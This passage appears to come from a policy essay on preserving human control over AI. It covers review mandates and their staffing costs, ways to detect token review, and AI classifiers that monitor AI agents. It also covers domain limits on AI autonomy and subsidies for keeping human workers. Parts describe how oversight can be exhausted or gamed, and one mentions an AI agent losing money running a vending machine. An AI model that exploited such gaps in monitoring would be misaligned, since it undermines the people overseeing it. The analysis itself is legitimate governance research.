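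A fairly good reviewer can raise the number of errors. Suppose a system is right in 95 per cent of 10,000 decisions, which leaves 500 errors. A reviewer who catches 39 per cent of them, as the programmers did, corrects 195. If the same reviewer wrongly overrules 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 285 new errors, and the total rises to 590. At this catch rate, review reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrules fewer than about 2 per cent of correct decisions. That limit falls as the system becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly overrule.

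### How many reviewers a mandate needs

Suppose a bank or welfare agency makes 10,000 covered decisions a day and each should get ten minutes of a person's time. Reviewing them would take 1,667 hours a day, or about 208 reviewers working eight hours each. If each reviewer can concentrate for only six hours, it would take 278. Six reviewers working eight-hour days would have about 17 seconds for each decision.

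Whether 208 people are too many depends on what is at stake. If each costs €60,000 a year and the office is open 250 days a year, review costs about €5 per decision. That is little for a mortgage or an operation but too much for a €10 refund, so a mandate has to exclude small decisions to be affordable for large ones.

Alternatively, six reviewers could spend the full ten minutes on each decision in a random sample. They would review 288 decisions a day, about 3 per cent of the total. In a week they would read 1,440 files, enough to notice a fault that affects one decision in twenty. But if the system wrongly refused an applicant, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that anybody looked at the file.

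Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every approval request uses up. Turan has modelled, but not tested on people, how an attacker could exhaust the reviewer with a flood of requests. A firm could also exhaust its own staff just by asking them to approve everything.

### Detecting review that exists only on paper

Courts have already dealt with token review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber replied that employees had checked the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic, and Uber hadn't shown what qualified them to judge. A lower court later ordered the company to pay €584,000 for not giving drivers information that the appeal court had ordered it to disclose. It helps that the company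 had to prove its review was real. But the drivers had to lose their work and sue before anyone examined it, and a regulator that wants to act earlier needs routine evidence. (Article 14 of the AI Act has produced no fines, because it doesn't bind anyone yet.)

The easiest evidence to collect is a log of how long each reviewer had a file open. It would immediately expose six people signing 10,000 decisions a day, but it wouldn't show whether a reviewer was reading the file. A firm could comply by disabling the "approve" button for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else. Tracking keystrokes would be worse, because it would penalise people who stop typing to think. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 62 per cent of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, against 43 per cent where they missed it. The programmers also spent longer on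 the defects they caught, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of that was presumably spent repairing the code, and a ten-minute minimum wouldn't by itself make anyone notice more defects.

A regulator could also ask how often reviewers overrule the system, but a low rate is ambiguous, as it is for clerks who confirm credit scores. Only an extreme figure, such as no decisions overruled in 100,000, would suggest that nobody is reviewing. Setting a minimum rate would ruin the measure, because a manager could tell staff to overrule two harmless decisions in every hundred. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking both review times and how often reviewers overrule the system, but they warn of this kind of gaming and that employers may use the data for other purposes, such as judging staff performance. A more informative check would be to have an independent expert assess a sample of overruled decisions,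 without knowing which answer came from the machine, and count how often the reviewer's answer was better.

Planted errors test whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is what the mandate is supposed to ensure. Someone inserts decisions known to be wrong into the reviewers' queue, records how many they stop, and withdraws the rest before they take effect. A hundred planted errors a month would measure the firm's catch rate to within about ten percentage points, and at 10,000 decisions a day that is only one file in roughly 2,000. A firm could cheat by planting easy errors or tipping off the staff, so an outsider should write the test files and make them resemble mistakes the system really makes.

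The tests may also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps only briefly. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, and overall the participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

Caseload caps are easy to check by comparing payroll with the number of decisions. If each decision must take at least ten minutes, a reviewer could sign at most 48 in an eight-hour day. A cap prevents the worst understaffing but can't make reviewers attentive, and a firm could still hire the cheapest people, give them other duties, or bundle fifty decisions into one "case". A cap therefore needs a definition of a case and a minimum qualification for reviewers.

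Personal liability gives the person who signs a reason to refuse an impossible workload. But it detects nothing until something goes wrong, and firms can weaken it by insuring the signatory or, as Green feared, by choosing someone junior to take the blame. It may even encourage rubber-stamping, since a reviewer who wrongly follows the machine has a better excuse than one who wrongly overrules it. The law should probably hold the director who sets the number of reviewers liable, and treat understaffing as the offence, whether or not a particular decision was wrong.

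Outside auditors can repeat a sample of decisions from the original files and compare their answers with the reviewers'. This catches both careless review and bad overrides, unless the firm chooses the sample or the auditor depends on the firm for future business. Auditors should also try using the reviewers' screens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A firm could exploit this, without recording it in any policy document, by requiring one click to approve a decision and a two-page form to refuse it.

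If a regulator could afford only two of these tools, planted errors and independent audits would be the best choice, because both test the quality of the review rather than look for signs that it took place. They also require the most expertise, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments are struggling to pay for the technical knowledge needed to supervise AI agents under the AI Act.

### AI systems that review AI systems

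An AI reviewer would avoid much of this trouble. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and did no worse late in a session than early. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as live supervisors of other agents, using a score that deducts points for interruptions. The best model gained 29 points. False alarms were fairly common, with 21 in 149 cases where the agent was succeeding.

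A mandate could keep a person checking after the AI reviewer, but that person might add very little. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused only six of those 116. Together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. A human who sees only what the AI reviewer forwards would also depend on it to choose the right files.

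AI-assisted review probably makes the mandate workable as a way of catching errors, at least where someone can test the reviewing system with planted errors. But catching errors then depends on whoever builds and configures that system. If the same company supplies both the agent and its reviewer, one flaw in training could affect both. A regulator could reduce this risk by running its own reviewing model. This may not be very expensive, since one of the two leading supervisors in *ReplayRCA* was a small model whose weights anyone can download.

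The bank with 10,000 decisions a day could then employ 202 fewer people, with only six testing the reviewing system. This would save on salaries but leave fewer people who could refuse to sign.

### What a perfect reviewer would protect

Suppose the bank keeps all 208 reviewers and they catch every error, meaning every departure from the bank's lending policy, which aims at reliable repayment. Over ten years, the AI system shifts credit from small shops to automated warehouses because the warehouses repay more reliably. Each decision follows the policy, so the reviewers approve it, and the town centres lose their shops. Perfect review would protect applicants from wrongful refusals, but it would barely change human influence over the bank's lending.

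To change that outcome, reviewers would need the right to object to the policy itself. The American judges had something close to this right, because they could reject the algorithm's recommendation for their own reasons. This kept pretrial detention under human control, but according to Green, the judges often used that control badly. A legislature that wants oversight to preserve human influence has to accept some bad decisions like these. If it wants only accuracy, it should probably allow fewer overrides as the systems improve.

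Green proposes that people exercise judgement earlier, before a public agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that people can oversee the system in the way it proposes, and it couldn't start until the justification had received democratic review and approval. People would then decide what the system is for and whether to delegate the work, which reviewers of single files don't get to decide. The proposal covers governments, and a private bank has no voters to give this approval. Even for a public agency, approval would need an expiry date and a plan for doing the work without the system, like those suggested for the sample clause on corporate investments.

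## Limits on AI autonomy in particular domains

An autonomy limit prevents an AI system from taking certain kinds of action, so unlike an oversight duty, it doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer. For example, an insurer's software that has no way to issue refusals can't refuse a claim, even if staff are too tired to review its decisions carefully.

Limiting AI autonomy blocks an AI's good decisions as well as its bad ones. Kulveit and colleagues propose "limiting AI autonomy in specific domains" but give no further detail. They expect companies to try harder to get around such a limit the more value it sacrifices. They also warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be in the countries whose people have lost the most influence. A limit is therefore most likely to last where AI offers little advantage, or where competitors fear what would happen without one.

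### Bans, licences, caps and human initiation

A ban is the simplest limit to state, but its effect depends on how the law defines the banned act. A legislature can also set less strict limits by licensing AI systems to act up to a certain degree, capping how much they do, or letting them act only after a person has started the process.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a licence called an autonomy certificate. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and a government agency, nonprofit or company would test the agent. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

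In the proposed test, examiners first run the agent without help and add human involvement only if it fails. The weakness is that an agent may get a low rating either because its designers made it stop and ask or because it is incompetent, and a regulator would want to license only the first kind.

Caps on scale limit the damage from unforeseen failures. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The loss was trivial because the business was tiny. A legal cap on an agent's spending would also limit losses if it covered all of an owner's agents together, since a thousand agents with $1,000 each can lose $1 million.

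Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. Osogami argues that a few actions are hardly more dangerous than one, but that nobody can be sure of this for thousands or millions of actions chosen to serve a goal. In the simplest version, a regulator would allow sequences of T actions once it knew that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. Osogami prefers this to thresholds on training compute, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, because an agent can also become more capable by computing for longer while it runs.

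Operators could easily log the count, but they would need a strict definition of an action, because an agent might write a script that performs 10,000 operations and report it as one. A cap of 100 would also require an agent that acts every three seconds to call a person every five minutes. If a click resets the counter, the cap becomes the kind of repeated approval that people in Anthropic's study gave almost automatically.

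### Scales of autonomy that a rule could cite

A rule that limits how autonomous an AI system may be needs a scale of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. It cites the levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents, but notes that the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy.

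Other scales use different criteria. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank them by how much the AI model, rather than the developer's code, controls what the program does. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ranks them by how independently they may act and treats which actions they may take as a separate question.

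| Scale | Lowest level | Middle levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | Does a single automated task | Does a growing range of tasks | Does all tasks without oversight or control |
| Feng and colleagues | User operates the agent | User collaborates, advises, then only approves | User can only watch or switch it off |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Model has no effect on program flow | Model picks a path, picks tools, then decides whether to continue | Model writes and runs new code |
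| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Only observes | Recommends, acts after approval, then acts alone within bounds | Also delegates to other agents |

The independence scale suits a statute best, because its levels correspond to things a law can forbid: recommending, acting after approval, acting alone, and delegating. The user-role scale could mislead lawmakers, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. An agent could therefore rank only as a collaborator even if it worked solely with other agents. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval, although it ranks one level lower.

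The EU's AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system but does not rank them. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that most agents fall under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

### The case against full autonomy in any domain

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents in any domain. They define these agents, the highest level on their scale of autonomy, as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper examines how users' handing over control affects fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness. Some, such as efficiency, may benefit, but risks to safety, security and privacy grow, because individually harmless steps can combine to cause harm and because an agent that writes its own code can act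 in ways its developers never thought to block. At the lower levels, developers still control which code the agent can access.

The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

Some researchers think fully autonomous agents would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, to be autonomous by nature and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such an AI as well. This addresses the claim that it would be autonomous by nature, since a capable system can still be required to ask for approval,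 but it doesn't address the argument about human error. Feng and colleagues are more permissive on that point. They think full autonomy may be justified where a user's intervention demonstrably makes the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment such as a simulation.

The definition is a bigger difficulty. Programmers now routinely use agents that write and run new code, yet according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. These claims are consistent only if full autonomy depends almost entirely on the words "beyond predefined constraints", and the paper doesn't specify how tight the constraints must be. The scale also doesn't track how much harm an agent could do. An agent that can only call a ready-made function for transferring money ranks in the middle, even though it could empty a bank account.

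A ban on the top level would also do little about gradual disempowerment. A government could hand nearly all its work to agents on the fourth level, just below the ban, and need its civil servants as little as if it had used the fifth. Limits for particular domains would at least cover the areas where people hold influence.

### Nuclear launch

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A briefing transcript archived by the American Presidency Project describes this as the first time the two countries had made the statement. It remains a political statement that doesn't define control, and no body inspects or enforces it.

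American law does little to enforce this limit. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but it attached no penalty. A 2023 bill would have let Congress enforce the limit by denying federal money to any system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass. In practice, the president and the military chain of command enforce the limit on themselves.

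The Lima wording covers only the decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review was broader and committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it. Including those actions matters more as AI enters the systems that supply the information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US plan to link nuclear command to a network in which AI sorts incoming data for commanders.

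Fujimoto and Benz also retell the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw a computer report five American missiles and, against procedure, declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. They ask whether a military AI system would leave room for that kind of disobedience. A president who had perhaps ten minutes to decide, and saw only facts selected by software, would still fully satisfy the Lima statement.

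### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense rule, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the yearly defence authorisation acts, cite a congressional analyst's reading that the directive doesn't require manual control. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then select and attack targets on its own.

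Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for an "urgent military need". The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress also gets yearly reports on approvals until the end of 2029 and a briefing whenever the department changes the directive.

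Congress can therefore find out about an exception, but only after the fact, and the department still decides what is appropriate. Its leadership wants to move quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote the phrase "speed wins" from a January 2026 strategy memo by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons operating without human control. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to support further talks. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a text.

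Fujimoto and Benz think each country has a selfish reason to want limits on the autonomy of military AI. A government may distrust its adversary's officers and still prefer them to a fully autonomous system that pursues military objectives without compassion. But every government would also like its own weapons to be faster than the other side's.

### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients or detect their emotions, and must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. AI may handle scheduling, billing and notes. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation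 can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The law almost immediately led the company behind Ash, an app marketed as AI for therapy, to block users in Illinois. But the act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and a general chatbot doesn't need to make that claim. Someone in Chicago who can't use Ash can still describe their panic attacks to ChatGPT. The law therefore protects the title of therapist and the market for advertised therapy better than it protects the activity itself. If clients move to general chatbots, human therapists will lose work without anyone breaking the law.

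### Dismissing and disciplining workers

California's Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have forbidden employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied "primarily" on one would have had to have a human reviewer examine the output and gather other relevant information. The state's Labor Commissioner could have enforced the rule, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that even innocuous tools would have triggered its notice requirements. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a successor, Senate Bill 947, in 2026.

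The bill's second tier was its best feature, because it would have covered employers who added a clerk just to get around the word "solely". But the bill's $500 penalty was weak. An employer that saved an hour of a manager's time on each of 1,000 dismissals might accept paying it for the few that led to a complaint.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter for people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A decision to suspend or terminate their account, or any other decision that harms them as much, "shall be taken by a human being". Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, so courts have yet to rule on how much thought that person must give the decision.

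### Why some limits are easier to enforce

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a limit on AI autonomy in launch decisions needs few signatures, but inspectors would still have to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show whether a person or a model runs a command system, and a government could install a different model the day after the inspectors left.

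The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of public and private actors, the worldwide spread of the necessary skills, and the use of the same research for both peaceful and hostile purposes. Most civilian uses of AI share all of these features.

Licensing makes up for some of this. Illinois has thousands of therapists, but they are on a register, and each has a livelihood to lose. With workplace limits, there are far too many employers to inspect, but every dismissed worker gets a letter and has a strong motive to find out who wrote it. In both cases somebody outside the organisation can see at least part of the forbidden act. A missile strike is visible too, but nobody can tell from the wreckage whether an officer or a program chose the target.

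### Drafting laws and allocating capital

In their work on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with legislatures than with therapists. They imagine politicians formally making the decisions while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, write the text, and explain existing law to them. A hypothetical limit in this domain is a parliamentary rule that no AI system may draft the operative text of a bill.

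The rule would have almost none of the advantages just described. Drafts come from ministries, members' staff, lobbyists and campaigners, most of whom need no licence. Only the vote is public. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its members learned only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. No particular person is harmed when an AI writes a clause, and American and British courts generally refuse to examine how a bill was written once it has passed. The parliament's own officers would have to enforce the rule, and they depend on the majority they would be policing.

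The ban might even be counterproductive. A legislator with two assistants often has to take drafts from lobbyists who employ lawyers, and an AI system could provide an alternative.

Regulating a step that people can see would be more practical. Before a vote, a legislature could require a bill's sponsor and a named drafter to explain each clause in a public committee session, without AI assistance. For 150 bills a year, with 40 clauses each and ten minutes per clause, this would take 1,000 hours, or 50 hours for each of 20 committees. Sponsors could rehearse AI-written answers, but at least two people would have to understand the text.

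Regulations that ministries issue without a parliamentary vote are probably the greater danger, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let governments introduce new ones almost instantly. Limiting the number a minister may sign, for example to ten a week, would give people time to read them.

For capital allocation, a regulator could reserve investment decisions for fund managers, whom many countries already license, as Illinois reserves therapy for therapists. But index funds already buy shares by formula, without anyone judging the companies. A legislature would have to explain why a fund may invest billions this way but may not use a model that reads the companies' accounts. It could answer that people chose the formula and can predict what it will buy, which suggests limiting unpredictable discretion rather than automation as such. The licence would also not cover companies investing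 their own money.

### Advice that is always followed

All of these limits still allow AI to give advice. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* clearly separates recommending from acting, but it describes what the software does, not how people respond to it. An agent with no power to act can determine every outcome if the official who holds that power always follows its recommendations. The CJEU dealt with this problem in the SCHUFA credit score case, and it also arises in the examples of the president's ten minutes and the politician's draft bill.

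California's privacy regulator has written one of the more careful tests of human involvement. Under its regulations, whose duties for automated decisions begin in January 2027, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This excludes a clerk who merely confirms the output, but not a competent manager who takes all these steps and agrees every time. Perhaps the manager should count, because the advice may be good.

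In a 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A rule could therefore require officials to record a provisional decision before seeing the system's. This takes longer, and it works only while officials can still reach a decision unaided. Alternatively, the system could supply evidence and options without ranking them, though whoever selects the options still makes part of the decision.

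A regulator could also measure how much the advice affects decisions by withholding it from a sample of cases. Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a year on business grants, and its staff decide 1,000 of them, chosen at random, without the advice. If they approve 70 per cent of applications with the advice and 55 per cent without it, the advice must be changing the outcome in at least 15 of every 100 cases. The figure could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

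Good advice is meant to change decisions, so strong influence alone wouldn't prove that the system had taken control. It would be more worrying if the staff couldn't finish the 1,000 cases on their own, because they would then have the legal power to reject the system's recommendations but no practical way to decide without them. Forbidding the system to issue the grants itself would make no difference until the agency had hired and trained people who could do the work.

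## Requirements and subsidies for human participation in key sectors

An agency that keeps staff who can decide cases without AI has to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues propose using part of the revenue from AI taxes "to subsidize human participation in key sectors". A legislature could also require participation by setting a minimum number of human workers or reserving certain posts for humans.

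Requirements and subsidies for human participation are meant to preserve implicit alignment, the dependence on people that keeps institutions "at least somewhat tethered to human needs and values". The paper argues that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. It cites South Korea and Taiwan, which had to invest in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

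On that reasoning, the key sectors are those where people's refusal to work would matter most, such as policing, the courts and tax collection. Most precedents come from transport and entertainment, where the motive was safety or pay.

The possible instruments differ mainly in who pays and how easily someone can end them. Companies and their customers pay for rules that require a minimum crew or a human operator, and the cost never appears in a public budget. A wage subsidy comes out of the public budget, so a finance minister can cut it in any year. A collective agreement needs no legislation, but workers can win one only while they have leverage. Reserving an official post for humans goes furthest, because the post's official acts are invalid unless a human performs them.

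### Two people on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives, and the conductor leads the crew, manages the cars and handles anything unusual. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019 because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. A court overturned the withdrawal, and the FRA adopted a minimum in April 2024.

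The rule has large exceptions. Smaller railroads may continue one-person operations that they had run for at least two years, and may start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety rules. The largest railroads need approval, which requires a detailed risk assessment and public comment. The FRA approves a plan if it is "as safe or safer than" using two people.

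The FRA still had no statistics showing that a second person prevents accidents. It relied on research into crews' workload, a rise of more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors, and testimony from railway workers. One former engineer said that when the horn and bell failed to warn a child on the track, the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and saved the child's life. The FRA also listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and automatic train control doesn't.

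On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one, reasoning that an agency does not have to wait for enough crashes to reach statistical certainty. The dissenting judge objected that the FRA had not linked the accidents to crew size. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, argues that one-person crews have operated safely. Administrations of both parties have supported the rule. Biden's FRA wrote it, and BLET, a union of locomotive engineers and trainmen, thanked the Trump administration for defending it.

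Most trains already had two-person crews, so the main cost of requiring them is the wages that railroads could otherwise have saved. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the railroads accused the FRA of ignoring this cost. The court disagreed, and gave the railroads' estimates less weight partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews.

The approval test makes the rule a poor model for preserving human influence, because the requirement can lapse once a machine does the conductor's job as safely. The FRA had little choice of test, since it made the rule under a safety statute. A legislature that wanted crews to keep their power to refuse would have to write that purpose into the law and accept paying for a second crew member who did not improve safety.

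### A person in the cab of a driverless truck

In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills requiring a human in every autonomous truck above about 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. According to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*, Newsom called the 2023 bill "unnecessary" because existing law already let the state regulate the technology. CCJ's *California lawmaker makes third attempt to limit driverless truck operations in state* (2025) describes a narrower bill from the same sponsor, which would have allowed driverless operation with some exceptions.

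California has since moved the other way. New rules let companies apply for permits to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, 2026, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive approval for testing (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, sued the state in August 2026. The union estimates that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). In October, the federal government set out a path towards wider use of autonomous trucks (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

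Bills in other states differ in what the human would have to do. The New York State Senate's *Requires human safety operators for certain autonomous vehicles* (2025) requires only that a person with the right licence be present in the vehicle. Land Line, a truckers' magazine, describes a Minnesota bill that would require someone to be ready to take over at any moment. That bill was stuck in committee, along with the state's other bills on autonomous trucks.

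A person who rides in a self-driving truck is at best overseeing it, and probably does that badly after six uneventful hours. For this to count as participation, a bill would have to assign the person some of the work, such as driving in towns or inspecting the load.

The cost could also be much higher than a driver's wages. US rules generally let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. If that limit applied to the person on board, a truck able to run for 20 hours a day would lose almost half its running time. Supporters of such bills sometimes cite jobs as well as safety. In a New York State Senate release, State Senator Pete Harckham defended an earlier New York bill partly as job security for more than 270,000 New Yorkers.

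### The Hollywood writers' agreement

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on AI in its contract with the studios. AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or rights. A studio has to tell writers if the material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

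A separate clause requires a television series to have at least three writers if it has six episodes or fewer, five if it has seven to twelve, and six if it has more, unless a single writer writes every episode. The guild valued the whole contract, including pay rises, at $233 million a year.

Television writing jobs nonetheless fell by 42 per cent in the 2023–24 season, by the guild's count, as the strike and studio cutbacks reduced the number of shows. The minimum for each series doesn't require studios to make any. The AI terms also protect pay and credit better than they protect human authorship, since a writer can, with the company's consent, use AI for much of the drafting.

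The contract ran until 1 May 2026, and writers have to renegotiate this kind of protection every few years. They won it in 2023 because studios couldn't produce scripts without them. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked, a strike would put much less pressure on the studios.

### What a wage subsidy would cost

Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same work for $5,000. To make the employer willing to keep the worker, the state has to cover the $55,000 difference each year. The table shows how this changes as AI gets cheaper.

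| Yearly cost of the AI substitute | Subsidy per post | Subsidy for one million posts |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $20 billion |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $40 billion |
| $5,000 | $55,000 | $55 billion |
| $500 | $59,500 | $59.5 billion |

A fixed subsidy soon stops working. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and AI costs $20,000, a $40,000 subsidy makes them equally expensive for the employer. If the price of AI then falls to $5,000, the worker still costs the employer $20,000, and the employer switches to AI. Once AI is very cheap, further price cuts hardly matter, because the gap between the two costs can't exceed the worker's full cost. Wage growth then matters more, since at 3 per cent a year the worker's cost rises to about $80,600 after ten years.

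These figures hold only if the human and the machine produce equally valuable work. If the worker's output is worth $80,000 and the AI system's is worth $150,000, the employer makes $20,000 from the worker and $145,000 from the machine. The subsidy would then have to be $125,000, more than twice the worker's cost. If the state let the employer use the AI system as well, it would never need to pay more than the worker's cost of $60,000. However, it might then be paying for a worker while the AI system does all the work.

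The government would also pay for jobs that AI would not have replaced. If a sector has three million workers and AI would replace one million of them, the government can't easily tell which million. Paying $55,000 for every worker would cost $165 billion, or $165,000 for each job saved.

Existing wage subsidies mostly deal with problems other than automation. Germany's short-time work scheme, for example, replaces part of the pay that employees lose when a firm cuts their hours in a slump. That support usually ends when demand recovers and the firm pays full wages again, but a subsidy that holds back automation would have no such natural end.

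### Whether a protected post gives its holder any power

The main objection to these requirements and subsidies is that workers whom an institution doesn't need, such as nurses whose wages the state pays, can't bargain with it. The arithmetic supports this objection for wage subsidies, because an employer that a $55,000 subsidy makes indifferent between a person and a machine has no reason to concede anything to the worker.

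Subsidised workers can still have political influence. Farm support takes roughly a third of the European Union's budget, although only about 4 per cent of the EU's workers are in agriculture. But farmers use that influence mostly to defend farm support and farming rules. Subsidised tax officials might protect their salaries just as successfully without a say in how the state treats taxpayers.

A legal minimum for human staffing gives workers more leverage, but a government can take that leverage away. In December 2022, when American rail unions were close to a strike, Congress imposed a contract that members of four of the twelve unions had rejected. The workers were important enough for Congress to intervene, but the intervention removed their right to strike over that contract. If trains could run themselves, a government could suspend the rule requiring a crew during a strike. The crew's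 leverage is also limited by how much the employer would have to pay to get around the law. If the fine for running without a crew were $500 a day, the railroad would have no reason to pay more than that to end a strike.

Posts reserved for humans can carry power even when nobody needs the holders' skills. In 1670 an English jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn for preaching in the street, and the judges fined the jurors and jailed those who didn't pay. A higher court then ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. Juries can restrain the state because it cannot convict certain defendants without them and may not punish them for refusing. They have this power even though there are cheaper ways to try a case, and perhaps more accurate ones.

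So the objection is only partly right. The holder of a protected post has power if an act is invalid without their participation, if they can refuse without losing the job, and if the government that wants the act done can't waive the requirement. A wage subsidy alone doesn't create any of these conditions.

### Which sectors have a good reason to keep people

The power to refuse orders matters most in the police, the army, prisons, courts and tax offices. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems under a government's control don't form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, so governments may want to automate these institutions early. An ordinary statute requiring human staff is weak protection, because a government that wants obedient machines may also control the legislature. A constitutional requirement would be harder to remove. It could start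 with police and prisons, where keeping people costs money but doesn't weaken the country against foreign armies.

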